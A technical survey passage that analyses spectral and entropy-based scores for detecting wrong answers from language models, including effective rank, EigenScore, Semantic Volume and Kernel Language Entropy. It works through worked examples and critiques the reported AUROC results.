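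A more accurate count of meanings is not necessarily better for detecting wrong answers. With five answers per question, the entropy that Pan and colleagues derive from SHADE had an average AUROC of 0.694, compared with 0.671 for plain discrete entropy. With ten answers, SHADE's entropy had 0.694 and discrete entropy 0.705, although SHADE still estimated the number of meanings more accurately. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* reports more encouraging results, with two estimators of the number of meanings ranking above all but one of the other methods that need only the text of the answers. The mixed results make sense because AUROC depends only on how the questions are ranked, so a more accurate count helps only where the error it corrects varies between questions.

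## Effective rank as a count of distinct answers

The rank of a representation matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, so even small differences in wording raise it. The effective rank, which Wang and colleagues use to detect hallucinations, gives less weight to directions with small singular values. Roy and Vetterli proposed it in *The Effective Rank* in 2007 for signal processing problems that require adjusting parameters until a matrix loses rank. Gradient methods cannot minimise the ordinary rank because it jumps between whole numbers, whereas the effective rank changes continuously.

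### Definition, bounds and invariances

Let a matrix $A$ have singular values $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_Q$, where $Q$ is the smaller of its number of rows and number of columns. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares that add up to one, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{erank}(A) = \exp\Big(-\sum_{k=1}^{Q} p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

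Roy and Vetterli prove that $1 \le \mathrm{erank}(A) \le \mathrm{rank}(A) \le Q$. The effective rank is 1 only if there is a single nonzero singular value, so every column is a multiple of the same vector. They compare the effective rank with the ordinary rank using a 4-by-4 matrix that depends on a correlation $\rho$. Both ranks are 4 at $\rho=0$, but at $\rho=0.9$ the effective rank is 1.49 while the ordinary rank is still 4.

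Multiplying the whole matrix by a nonzero constant, rotating all the columns together, or reordering them leaves the effective rank unchanged. The overall scale of a model's hidden states therefore doesn't affect it. Rescaling a single column does change it. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length have an effective rank of 2, but doubling the length of one lowers it to 1.89.

### When the effective rank equals the true rank

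The effective rank is at most the true rank $r$, and equals it exactly when all nonzero singular values are equal. This is because the entropy of $r$ shares is at most $\ln r$, and only equal shares reach that maximum.

Wang and colleagues state too narrow a condition. They say the two ranks are equal only if all columns point in the same direction, or if all columns have the same length and are perpendicular to one another. The matrix with columns $e_1, e_1, e_2, e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors, is a counterexample. Its singular values are $\sqrt2, \sqrt2, 0, 0$, so its rank and effective rank are both 2, although its columns fit neither description. Their proof reaches the correct condition, and the mistake is only in restating it in terms of columns.

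They leave out a case that is important for counting answers. If a model gives two answers five times each and their embeddings are perpendicular, the effective rank is exactly 2. Under the narrower condition, the count could be exact only if all ten answers were the same or all were different.

### From ten answers to one score

The algorithm of Wang and colleagues has four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1.0.
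2. For each answer, take the last token's hidden state at the middle layer, a vector with 4,096 coordinates in the smaller models they tested.
3. Make these ten vectors the columns of a matrix and compute its singular values.
4. Divide the singular values by their sum, compute the entropy and take the exponential.

The result lies between 1 and 10, and a high value suggests that the model's answer is wrong. The method needs several answers but no training data or entailment model. Wang and colleagues argue that a single answer is not enough because random variation within it hides the signs of missing knowledge.

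The paper does not scale the hidden states to length 1. In one of its examples, ten identical answers from Llama-2-7B give a single nonzero singular value of 76.35, whereas ten identical vectors of length 1 would give $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16. The lack of scaling probably matters little, at least for that model, because the singular values in all three of the paper's examples for it imply the same average hidden-state length, about 24.

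### Singular values or their squares

With ideal embeddings, the eigenvalues in the example of Leeds, York and Hull are 6, 3 and 1, which gives a count of 2.45. The singular values of the embedding matrix are the square roots of these eigenvalues: 2.45, 1.73 and 1. Their shares of the total are 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so the effective rank is 2.82.

Taking square roots makes the shares more equal, just as sampling at temperature 2 makes token probabilities more equal. The effective rank of the embedding matrix is therefore never lower than the count from the eigenvalues, and rare answers have more influence on it.

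Both conventions are in use. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) computes the effective rank from the singular values of the embedding matrix itself, as Wang and colleagues do. Each column of the matrix stands for an image, and a high effective rank is a good sign because the embeddings fill many directions. Garrido and colleagues advise comparing only training runs of the same method, since other things besides rank affect performance.

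*Diff-eRank* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2024) instead applies the formula to the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which are proportional to squared singular values, so "effective rank" can refer to two different numbers for the same vectors. The matrix is built from the token vectors of one sentence, after centring and scaling to length 1. The paper measures how far training lowers the effective rank. On one benchmark, the drop grew from 4.6 for an OPT model with 125 million parameters to 7.3 for one with 13 billion.

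The squared version better fits the interpretation as a number of dimensions. For a correlation or covariance matrix, Del Giudice (2020) describes effective dimensionality as the equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance. Roy and Vetterli likewise justify their measure by treating the singular values of $A$ as variances. They take $R$ independent random vectors with $M$ coordinates each and form every product of one coordinate from each vector, which gives $M^R$ products. As $R$ grows, about $\mathrm{erank}(A)^R$ coefficients can approximate all of these products with vanishing error, so each vector needs $\mathrm{erank}(A)$ coefficients on average. But when the columns of a matrix are sampled embeddings, the average squared length along each direction is proportional to the squared singular value, so their argument supports 2.45 for the example rather than 2.82.

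Wang and colleagues interpret the effective rank as the "effective number of distinct semantic categories". In their example with three categories, probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.89 effective categories, while probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 give 2.97. They consider the lower number appropriate because the small probabilities are more likely to be noise than real alternatives. But their algorithm doesn't produce these numbers. Ten answers in groups of 8, 1 and 1 have an effective rank of 2.63 even with ideal embeddings, so the two rare answers count for much more than in their example.

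This can also change which questions look most uncertain. An even split between two answers has an effective rank of 2, lower than the 2.63 for the 8-1-1 split, but its discrete semantic entropy is higher, at 0.69 nats compared with 0.64. The even split is arguably more worrying because, if only one answer is right, a randomly chosen sample is right at most half the time, compared with up to 80% of the time for the 8-1-1 split.

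With imperfect embeddings, the choice of convention matters even more.

| Sampled answers | Meanings | Count from eigenvalues | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 6, 3 and 1, perpendicular | 3 | 2.45 | 2.82 |
| Two rival answers, equally common, cosine 0.9 | 2 | 1.22 | 1.62 |
| Ten paraphrases, all cosines 0.99 | 1 | 1.07 | 2.77 |
| Ten paraphrases, all cosines 0.9 | 1 | 1.65 | 5.81 |

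The effective rank is better at separating competing answers with similar embeddings, but it greatly exaggerates differences in wording. Ten paraphrases of one answer can have an effective rank of nearly 6. It is therefore reasonable to interpret the effective rank as the number of meanings only if a model repeats itself word for word or if paraphrases have almost identical hidden states.

### What the score counts in practice

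Short answers often repeat word for word. Wang and colleagues list the answers and singular values for twelve questions. For each question, the number of singular values above rounding error equals the number of different texts among the ten answers. The effective rank cannot exceed the rank, so it is at most the number of different texts, regardless of their meaning.

In one example, Llama-2-7B was asked what became an official language of Canada in 1969. It answered "french" six times, "Quebec" three times and "constitution" once. The effective rank was 2.82, the value these counts would give if the embeddings of the three answers were perfectly perpendicular. The hidden states of the three answers must therefore be nearly perpendicular, despite the anisotropy that other studies have measured in language models.

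The other examples show why a good count of texts can still be a poor guide to errors:

- Llama-2-7B placed the sphenoid bone in the skull five times, the brain three times and the head twice. The effective rank was 2.86, almost the same as for the question about Canada, but its main answer there was right and its main answer here ("brain") was wrong.
- Asked for whom the temple of Vesta was built, Mistral-7B answered "Vesta" seven times and "the goddess vesta" three times. These mean the same and are correct, but the effective rank was 1.71. On a question about British citizenship, the same model named one act nine times and a different act once, and the effective rank was slightly lower, at 1.70.
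- Mistral-7B gave the same wrong answer, "the corrupt", all ten times when asked whom Frick removed from the police force. The effective rank was 1.00.

If the hidden states in the Vesta example have similar lengths, the singular values imply a cosine of about 0.8 between the two wordings. Squaring the singular values would reduce the count from 1.71 to 1.33, closer to the correct value of 1, but it would not fix the comparison with the citizenship question, which would score 1.31.

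### How well the score detects wrong answers

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, all released in 2023. They used four question sets: TriviaQA, BioASQ, SQuAD (based on Wikipedia passages) and Natural Questions (real search queries). They compared the effective rank with five other scores:

- EigenScore;
- semantic entropy;
- discrete semantic entropy;
- an entropy of the token probabilities, adjusted for length; and
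- P(False), which uses an extra prompt to have the model check its own answer.

The table shows the AUROC of the effective rank with ten answers, followed by its difference from the best of the five other scores. All the results depend on using ROUGE-L to label answers as correct or incorrect.

| Question set | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.7877 (+0.0075) | 0.7407 (+0.0017) | 0.7634 (+0.0055) |
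| SQuAD | 0.7212 (+0.0013) | 0.7259 (−0.0122) | 0.7208 (−0.0030) |
| BioASQ | 0.8447 (+0.0010) | 0.8234 (+0.0019) | 0.8563 (+0.0050) |
| Natural Questions | 0.7029 (−0.0027) | 0.7284 (+0.0014) | 0.7658 (−0.0020) |
| Average | 0.7641 (+0.0018) | 0.7546 (+0.0029) | 0.7766 (+0.0019) |

The effective rank had the highest AUROC in 8 of the 12 cases, but never by more than 0.0075. For Llama-2-7B, its average was 0.7641, compared with 0.7623 for EigenScore. The largest gap in the table went against the effective rank, on SQuAD with Llama-2-13B. On SQuAD, the effective rank did worse than discrete semantic entropy for both Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, whether Wang and colleagues sampled 10, 15 or 20 answers. One possible reason is that SQuAD's reference answers can be whole phrases, which leave more room for differences in wording. Semantic entropy can merge answers that differ only in wording, while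 the effective rank counts them as partly different.

The results tables give one AUROC per case, without error bars. An AUROC of 0.76 measured on 1,000 questions, half of them answered wrongly, has a standard error of about 0.015. The difference between two scores on the same questions is less noisy, because easy and hard questions affect both scores alike, but a gap of 0.002 is still too small to interpret on its own.

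The results for different numbers of answers also suggest considerable noise. On TriviaQA with Llama-2-13B, the AUROC of the effective rank was 0.741 with 10 answers, 0.776 with 15 and 0.744 with 20. Chance is a simpler explanation for this uneven effect than Wang and colleagues' view that each task has its own best number of answers, especially as the AUROCs of EigenScore and semantic entropy rose and fell in the same way.

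The evidence that effective rank has a small advantage over EigenScore is better. Across all models, question sets and numbers of answers, effective rank had the higher AUROC in 31 of 36 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, since they reuse the same models and question sets, but the pattern is fairly consistent. With ten answers, the average advantage was only about 0.003, which would rarely be a reason to prefer one score over the other.

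### Sample size, temperature and time

Generating 20 answers instead of 10 raised the average AUROC from 0.764 to 0.783 for Llama-2-7B, from 0.755 to 0.759 for Llama-2-13B, and from 0.777 to 0.788 for Mistral-7B. These gains are larger than most of the differences between methods, but require twice as many answers.

The temperature matters more. At temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0, the effective rank had a higher average AUROC than any other score on Mistral-7B. P(False) was better by an average of 0.027 at 0.1 and 0.020 at 2.0. This makes sense because P(False) is based on a direct check of an answer and depends less on how much the sampled answers vary.

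Wang and colleagues report an average of 9.5 seconds per question for both the effective rank and EigenScore, and 11.7 seconds for semantic entropy. Computing the singular values of ten vectors takes almost no time, so nearly all of the 9.5 seconds goes to generating the answers. The method is therefore faster than semantic entropy, which also requires comparing the answers' meanings, but it still takes much more computation than generating a single answer.

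### Adding more layers per answer

The choice of layers had little effect on the AUROC for any of the three models. For each model and number of answers, the average AUROCs for the middle layer, the last layer, the middle five and the last five were within 0.01 of one another. A likely reason is that changing the layer does not change which answers are exact repeats.

Using five layers per answer, and therefore fifty columns, changes what the effective rank counts. Suppose all ten answers are identical. With one layer per answer, the effective rank is 1, but with five, the matrix contains five different vectors, each repeated ten times. If every pair of these five vectors has a cosine of 0.9, the effective rank is 3.23, even though there is only one distinct answer. Wang and colleagues found an effective rank of around 1.9 for three consecutive layers of a single response, so differences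 between layers are large enough to matter.

If the answers differ too, both kinds of difference contribute to the effective rank. In a simple model, the inner product of two columns is the similarity of their answers multiplied by the similarity of their layers. The effective rank of all fifty columns is then the effective rank of the answers multiplied by that of the layers. For answers in groups of 6, 3 and 1, this gives 2.82 × 3.23, or about 9.1, although there are only three meanings. The AUROC can stay almost the same because multiplying every question's score by a similar factor hardly changes the order of the scores. In real hidden states, however, the similarity between layers can depend on the answer. A high effective rank over fifty columns could then come from answers that disagree, from hidden states that change a lot between layers, or from both, and we cannot tell which from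 the effective rank alone.

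## The log-determinant score and its link to entropy

Chen and colleagues' EigenScore uses the same kind of matrix as the effective rank, with one column per sampled answer. The effective rank depends only on each singular value's share of the total. EigenScore averages the logarithms of the eigenvalues, so their absolute size matters too. This makes its values harder to interpret, and the claim that they represent an entropy is true only in a limited sense.

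### The determinant as a squared volume

Let $Z$ be the matrix whose $K$ columns are the answers' embeddings, each with $d$ coordinates. The score is

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\ln\det(\Sigma+\alpha I_K) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln(\lambda_i+\alpha), \qquad \Sigma = Z^\top J_d Z$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$. The matrix $J_d$ subtracts from each embedding the average of its own coordinates, and $\alpha$ is a small constant, 0.001 in the paper. The two forms are equal because a determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. A high score suggests a wrong answer.

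The determinant of a Gram matrix is a squared volume. For two unit vectors at an angle $\theta$, it is $1-\cos^2\theta = \sin^2\theta$, the squared area of the parallelogram they span. At 60 degrees, the determinant is 0.75. Three vectors span a slanted box, and ten span its ten-dimensional equivalent. If two answers have identical embeddings, the box is flat, so the determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Adding $\alpha$ to every eigenvalue keeps the score finite.

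Sampled answers often repeat, so $\alpha$ has a large effect. Take the example of Leeds, York and Hull, with perpendicular unit vectors whose coordinates average zero. The eigenvalues are 6, 3, 1 and seven zeros, and the score is

$$\frac{\ln 6.001+\ln 3.001+\ln 1.001+7\ln 0.001}{10} = \frac{2.89-48.35}{10} = -4.55$$

Almost all of this comes from the seven zeros. If $\alpha$ is 0.000001 instead, the same ten answers score −9.38.

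### What the regularisation, scale and sample size change

The table compares the score with discrete semantic entropy for several sets of ten answers. Answers with different meanings are perpendicular.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | $\alpha = 10^{-6}$ | $\alpha = 0.001$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | −12.20 | −5.99 | −1.84 |
| Groups of 5 and 5 | 0.69 | −10.73 | −5.20 | −1.52 |
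| Groups of 8, 1 and 1 | 0.64 | −9.46 | −4.63 | −1.38 |
| Groups of 6, 3 and 1 | 0.90 | −9.38 | −4.55 | −1.31 |
| Ten paraphrases, all cosines 0.99 | 0 | −3.92 | −3.83 | −1.76 |
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At $\alpha=0.001$, each additional distinct embedding raises the score by about 0.7, while dividing the ten answers differently among three groups changes it by at most 0.15. EigenScore is therefore close to a count of distinct embeddings and hardly reflects how often each one occurs. Like the effective rank, it gives an even split between two answers a lower uncertainty score than an 8-1-1 split.

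The constant $\alpha$ is a numerical safeguard, but it also sets how different two embeddings must be before the difference counts. At $\alpha = 0.001$, ten near-identical paraphrases score as more uncertain than answers naming three different cities, while at 0.1 they score as less uncertain. Changing $\alpha$ can therefore reorder the questions and change the AUROC.

The length of the vectors matters for the same reason. Doubling every length multiplies the eigenvalues by four, which raises the score for Leeds, York and Hull from −4.55 to −4.13. The increase is 1.39 for ten perpendicular answers and 0.14 for ten identical ones. Because the change depends on the answers, subtracting a constant cannot correct for it.

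Published spectra differ in scale. For ten identical answers from LLaMA-7B, Chen and colleagues report an eigenvalue of 5.24. For ten identical answers from Llama-2-7B, Wang and colleagues report a singular value that corresponds to an eigenvalue of 5,829. The difference may be because Chen and colleagues divided by the number of coordinates, as standard covariance routines do, although the formula in their paper has no such step. A regularisation of 0.001 has a very different effect at these two scales.

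The number of answers also affects the score. Twenty answers in groups of 12, 6 and 2 have the same proportions as ten in groups of 6, 3 and 1, but they score −5.62 instead of −4.55 because a larger share of them are repeats.

EigenScore can rank questions for one model when the layer, the type of embedding, the number of answers and $\alpha$ stay fixed. Its values cannot be compared between models whose hidden states differ in length, and a threshold chosen for one set-up does not apply to another.

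### The published examples

Chen and colleagues list sampled answers and eigenvalues for questions from Natural Questions. As in the examples for the effective rank, the number of eigenvalues above the floor set by $\alpha$ matches the number of different texts among the answers. LLaMA-7B gave 1969 in nine of ten answers, in several wordings, when asked when Mass in Latin ended, and the score was −1.59. It named five different people when asked who said "I will not go quietly into the night", and the score was nearly the same, at −1.61.

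Both scores are above the detection threshold of −1.74, and both answers count as wrong, so the paper records two successes. For the question about Mass, however, the high score came mainly from differences in wording. The reference answer was "from 1967 onwards", and the model consistently gave a different year.

These scores match the printed eigenvalues only if the logarithms are to base 10. On that scale, the Leeds, York and Hull example scores −1.97. The base doesn't affect the AUROC, but it matters to anyone who wants to reuse the threshold.

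### Results on early models

The main experiments covered LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B, released in 2022 and 2023. Chen and colleagues compared EigenScore with several simpler scores, including:

- lexical similarity, the average word overlap (ROUGE-L) between pairs of sampled answers;
- length-normalised entropy, the average negative log-probability per token over the sampled answers; and
- perplexity, which they compute as the same average for a single answer.

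The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models, with correctness judged by embedding similarity. Only the EigenScore figures include feature clipping, which truncates extreme activations.

| Question set | EigenScore | Lexical similarity | Length-normalised entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.788 | 0.736 | 0.663 | 0.627 |
| SQuAD | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.693 | 0.583 |
| Natural Questions | 0.775 | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.746 |
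| TriviaQA | 0.820 | 0.812 | 0.822 | 0.836 |

EigenScore led clearly on CoQA and SQuAD, but perplexity did best on TriviaQA for all three models. Chen and colleagues point out that most TriviaQA answers are only one or two words, so averaging token probabilities works well. EigenScore also needs ten answers where perplexity needs one, which puts it at a practical disadvantage on short factual questions.

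EigenScore's lead depends on how strictly correctness is defined. For LLaMA-7B on CoQA, raising the required ROUGE-L score from 0.3 to 0.7 increased EigenScore's AUROC from 0.764 to 0.835 and its advantage over lexical similarity from 0.006 to 0.042. On CoQA, EigenScore also beat semantic entropy by 0.06 to 0.13 under the ROUGE-L criterion, but the semantic entropy figures came from another paper, so the two methods may not have scored the same answers.

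### Does the score represent differential entropy?

Differential entropy extends Shannon entropy to continuous variables by replacing the sum over outcomes with an integral over a probability density. For a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions with covariance matrix $C$, it is

$$h = \tfrac12\ln\det C + \tfrac d2(\ln 2\pi+1)$$

Chen and colleagues cite this formula and conclude that EigenScore represents the differential entropy of the answers in embedding space. The formula holds only if $C$ has full rank. Ten answers vary in at most nine directions around their average, so the covariance matrix estimated from them in 4,096 dimensions has at least 4,087 zero eigenvalues. Its determinant is therefore zero, and the formula gives an entropy of minus infinity.

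The regularised score does have a link to a Gaussian. Let $\tilde Z = J_d Z$. Since $\tilde Z\tilde Z^\top$ and $\tilde Z^\top\tilde Z$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues,

$$\ln\det(\tilde Z\tilde Z^\top+\alpha I_d) = K E + (d-K)\ln\alpha$$

The left side determines the entropy of a Gaussian with covariance $\tilde Z\tilde Z^\top+\alpha I_d$, so for fixed $d$, $K$ and $\alpha$, EigenScore ranks questions exactly as this entropy does. But the choice of $\alpha$ determines most of the entropy. In the Leeds, York and Hull example, $KE$ is −45, while the other term is about −28,000 and comes from the 4,086 directions about which the ten answers contain no information.

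This Gaussian's covariance is also not the covariance of the answers, because $J_d$ doesn't remove the vector they all share. In the Leeds, York and Hull example, subtracting the average answer vector instead would lower the score from −4.55 to −5.36.

A Gaussian describes repeated answers poorly. The ten answers in the example occupy just three points, and a distribution concentrated on separate points has no density and a differential entropy of minus infinity. Even if the answers varied continuously within tight clusters, the formula would overstate their entropy, because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of any continuous distribution with the same covariance. It is safer to interpret EigenScore as a regularised log-volume, which cannot be converted directly into semantic entropy.

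### One name, several implementations

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, tested 16 hallucination detectors under a common protocol, including their own version of EigenScore. It keeps $\alpha$ at 0.001 and uses base-10 logarithms, but differs from the original in other ways:

- It takes hidden states from the last layer by default, instead of the middle one.
- It averages the hidden states of all the answer's tokens, instead of using only the last token's.
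- It uses five answers sampled at temperature 1.0, instead of ten at 0.5.
- It computes a covariance "across stochastic samples", which suggests subtracting the average answer, although the description does not specify the centring.

The first two changes go against the original findings. For LLaMA-7B on CoQA, Chen and colleagues found that the final layer did much worse than layers near the middle, and that using the last token worked better than averaging over tokens. EigenScore's weak results in *OpenHalDet* are therefore evidence about this version and may understate how well the original performs.

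If the covariance is centred on the average answer, ten identical answers score exactly −3, compared with −2.63 in Chen and colleagues' examples. The layer, the averaging over tokens and the centring can all affect the AUROC, so a result for "EigenScore" means little without these details.

### Semantic Volume

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Volume*, apply a log-determinant to embeddings from a separate text encoder, so their method also works for closed models. (Hoche and colleagues use the same name for the log-determinant in EigenScore without the division by $K$.) The method has four steps:

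1. Sample about 20 answers to a question or, to test whether the question itself is ambiguous, have a language model write 20 variations of it.
2. Embed each text and scale the embeddings to length 1.
3. Project the embeddings onto a few principal components, the directions in which they vary most. The main experiments keep 20 for answers and 10 for questions.
4. Compute $\ln\det(V^\top V+\epsilon I)$, where the columns of $V$ are the projected embeddings and $\epsilon=10^{-10}$.

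The determinant depends as much on the smallest eigenvalues as on the largest, so $\epsilon$ can affect the score, although Li, Yu and colleagues argue that it is negligible because it is tiny compared with the largest eigenvalue. Twenty vectors in ten dimensions have at least ten zero eigenvalues, each of which contributes $\ln 10^{-10} = -23$. If the other ten eigenvalues are nonzero, this contribution is the same for every question and need not affect the ranking. Repeated answers are a bigger problem because each repeat can replace an ordinary eigenvalue with a zero, which contributes another −23. Li, Yu and colleagues report that exact repeats were rare in their data, but repeats are common among the short answers that Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues list.

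The paper also offers a proof that Semantic Volume equals the differential entropy of the embeddings plus a constant. The proof assumes that the embeddings, before scaling to length 1, follow a Gaussian distribution around the embedding of the original text. Reducing the number of dimensions helps because the embeddings of twenty texts can have a full-rank covariance matrix in ten dimensions. The proof then treats two terms as constants and drops them, although both vary between questions.

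One of these terms contains the total variance of the embeddings. The proof approximates scaling each embedding to length 1 by dividing every embedding by the square root of this total. Doubling the spread of the answers then raises the differential entropy in 20 dimensions by $20\ln 2$, or about 13.9, but leaves Semantic Volume unchanged. The other term depends on the average embedding, which also differs from question to question. Therefore, the further claim that the two measures lead to essentially the same decisions does not follow.

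The Gaussian assumption has partial support. Li, Yu and colleagues compared the distances of the embeddings from their mean with those expected under a Gaussian. The fit met their threshold of $R^2 > 0.8$ for 90.5% of the sets of question variations but only 71.4% of the sets of answers.

They also describe semantic entropy as a special case of their measure, but the two can rank uncertainty differently even with perfect embeddings. As with EigenScore, responses split 8-1-1 among three answers have a larger regularised volume but a lower semantic entropy than responses split evenly between two.

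The experimental results are stronger than the theory. On 5,000 TriviaQA questions, half of which Llama-3.2-1B answered wrongly, Semantic Volume had an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.739 for semantic entropy and 0.733 for lexical similarity. On SQuAD, its AUROC was 0.688, compared with 0.649 for semantic entropy. The standard deviations over three runs were about 0.01 or less for these methods, so the differences are unlikely to be sampling noise. But the comparison doesn't include EigenScore or any other spectral score, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the determinant and how much from the encoder.

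The results for ambiguous questions are much weaker. On CLAMBER, a set of about 3,000 questions, half of them ambiguous, Semantic Volume classified 58.0% correctly, compared with 57.3% for ChatGPT with step-by-step prompting. The F1 score combines the share of ambiguous questions found with the share of questions labelled ambiguous that really are. Semantic Volume scored 0.691, and labelling every question as ambiguous would give 0.667.

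## Von Neumann entropy and the calibration of eigenvalues

EigenScore takes the logarithm of each eigenvalue, and the effective rank takes the square root of each. Both operations magnify small eigenvalues, which often reflect differences in wording. Von Neumann entropy instead treats the eigenvalues of a density matrix directly as probabilities. Nikitin and colleagues use it in Kernel Language Entropy, and Gruber and colleagues examine how far these eigenvalues can be trusted as probabilities.

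### Definition and properties

For a density matrix $\rho$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$, the von Neumann entropy is

$$S(\rho) = -\mathrm{Tr}(\rho\ln\rho) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i$$

where $0\ln 0$ counts as 0. The exponential of this entropy is the count that gives 2.45 for the example of Leeds, York and Hull. The measure comes from quantum mechanics, where a density matrix describes a statistical mixture of pure states. By analogy, Nikitin and colleagues think of each answer as a mixture of pure meanings.

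The entropy has three useful properties:

- It lies between 0, when one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, and $\ln n$, when all eigenvalues are equal.
- Rotating all the embeddings together leaves it unchanged, so it depends on the angles between answers and not on the coordinate system.
- It is concave, which means that the entropy of an average of density matrices is at least the average of their entropies. If one model always answers Leeds and another always answers York, each has an entropy of 0, but pooling their answers equally gives $\ln 2$, or 0.69. (Concavity also allows a method called Spectral Uncertainty to split the entropy into two non-negative parts.)

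### How paraphrases affect three measures

Suppose the answers within each group now differ slightly in wording, with pairwise cosines of 0.99. The seven zero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix rise to 0.01. The other three change too little to affect the results much, so the table keeps them at 6, 3 and 1. The last column gives the change as a share of the distance between ten identical answers and ten perpendicular ones.

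| Measure | Exact repeats | With paraphrases | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential of von Neumann entropy | 2.45 | 2.58 | 1% |
| Effective rank | 2.82 | 4.53 | 19% |
| EigenScore ($\alpha=0.001$) | −4.55 | −2.87 | 28% |

The seven small eigenvalues make up only 0.7% of the total, so they add little to the von Neumann entropy. The effective rank uses their square roots, which are 0.1 each and make up 12% of the sum of the singular values. In EigenScore, each of the seven terms rises from $\ln 0.001$ to $\ln 0.011$, an increase of 2.4, even though the eigenvalues are still tiny compared with 6.

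A noise-sensitive score can rank questions partly by the form of their answers, because one-word answers often repeat exactly while sentences rarely do. Equal noise on every question would not necessarily change the ranking or the AUROC. Von Neumann entropy reduces the effect of answer form because it is less sensitive to noise, but this also makes it respond weakly to real disagreement between answers with similar embeddings.

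### Kernel Language Entropy

Kernel Language Entropy applies von Neumann entropy to similarities from an entailment model. The main version works as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to the question, each a brief but complete sentence.
2. Run the entailment model on every pair of answers in both directions. Each direction contributes 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, so the weight $W_{ij}$ between two answers ranges from 0 to 2.
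3. Form the graph Laplacian $L = D - W$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ contains the total weight of each answer's connections.
4. Compute the heat kernel $K = e^{-tL}$, where $t$ is a positive constant.
5. Rescale $K$ so that every diagonal entry is $1/10$, which makes it a density matrix, and compute its entropy.

The heat kernel describes how heat would spread through the graph. If one answer starts hot, the entries in its row show how much heat has reached each other answer after time $t$. Heat can also travel indirectly, so two answers become more similar if both are similar to a third.

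The table shows what this procedure gives if the entailment model makes no mistakes, so that answers in the same group entail each other and answers in different groups contradict each other. It uses the paper's default of $t = 0.3$.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Entropy of the heat kernel |
|---|---|---|
| All the same meaning | 0 | 0.15 |
| Groups of 8, 1 and 1 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Groups of 5 and 5 | 0.69 | 1.37 |
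| Groups of 6, 3 and 1 | 0.90 | 1.45 |
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The two columns rank the five cases in the same order. Both score an even split between two answers higher than an 8-1-1 split, whereas the effective rank and EigenScore score the 8-1-1 split higher. The values in the two columns differ because heat has not spread evenly within each group by time 0.3, so answers with the same meaning still count as slightly different.

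A larger $t$ would make the two columns agree more closely in this example. But when the entailment model labels some pairs as neutral, those pairs connect the groups, and if the whole graph is connected, the entropy falls to zero as $t$ grows. Even at $t=0.3$, ten different answers score 2.30 if every pair is a contradiction but only 1.30 if every pair is neutral, which is less than the score for an even split between two contradictory answers.

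Nikitin and colleagues suggest two ways to choose $t$. One is to test several values on questions with known answers. The other, which needs no such questions, is to add edges to an artificial graph, track how fast the entropy falls, and rule out values of $t$ for which it collapses almost at once. The two approaches gave similar results.

### In what sense it generalises semantic entropy

The paper proves that for any grouping of answers by meaning, some density matrix has a von Neumann entropy equal to the semantic entropy. The proof constructs the matrix. For a group $C_i$ with $m_i$ answers and total probability $p(C_i\mid x)$, take the block

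$$K_i = \frac{p(C_i\mid x)}{m_i}\,J_{m_i}$$

and place these blocks along the diagonal, with zeros elsewhere. Since $J_{m_i}$ has one nonzero eigenvalue, $m_i$, each block contributes the single nonzero eigenvalue $p(C_i\mid x)$. The eigenvalues of the whole matrix are therefore the group probabilities, and their entropy is the semantic entropy. Unlike the ideal Gram matrix, this construction can use the model's own probabilities instead of the share of sampled answers in each group.

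The theorem guarantees only that a suitable matrix exists, and the heat kernel is generally a different matrix, as the example with groups of 6, 3 and 1 shows. Such a matrix is easy to construct, because placing any set of probabilities on the diagonal of a matrix gives a density matrix with the same entropy. The better argument for the method is that it can distinguish cases that semantic entropy treats as equal, such as three unrelated answers and three closely related ones.

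### Results on wrong answers

Nikitin and colleagues tested 12 models on five question sets, including SVAMP, a set of maths word problems. They used Llama 3 8B to check whether each answer was correct. The table gives AUROCs for the largest model in each of two families. P(True), like P(False), is based on the model's own check of its answer.

| Question set | Llama 2 70B: semantic entropy | P(True) | Heat kernel | Falcon 40B: semantic entropy | P(True) | Heat kernel |
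|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Natural Questions | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SQuAD | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| SVAMP | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Most of these values have an uncertainty of about 0.03, so individual gaps are often too small to interpret, but the heat kernel beat semantic entropy in nine of the ten cases. Nikitin and colleagues also compared several versions of their method in 48 experiments, and the heat kernel version did best overall. The advantage over earlier methods was clear for instruction-tuned models but only marginal for the others.

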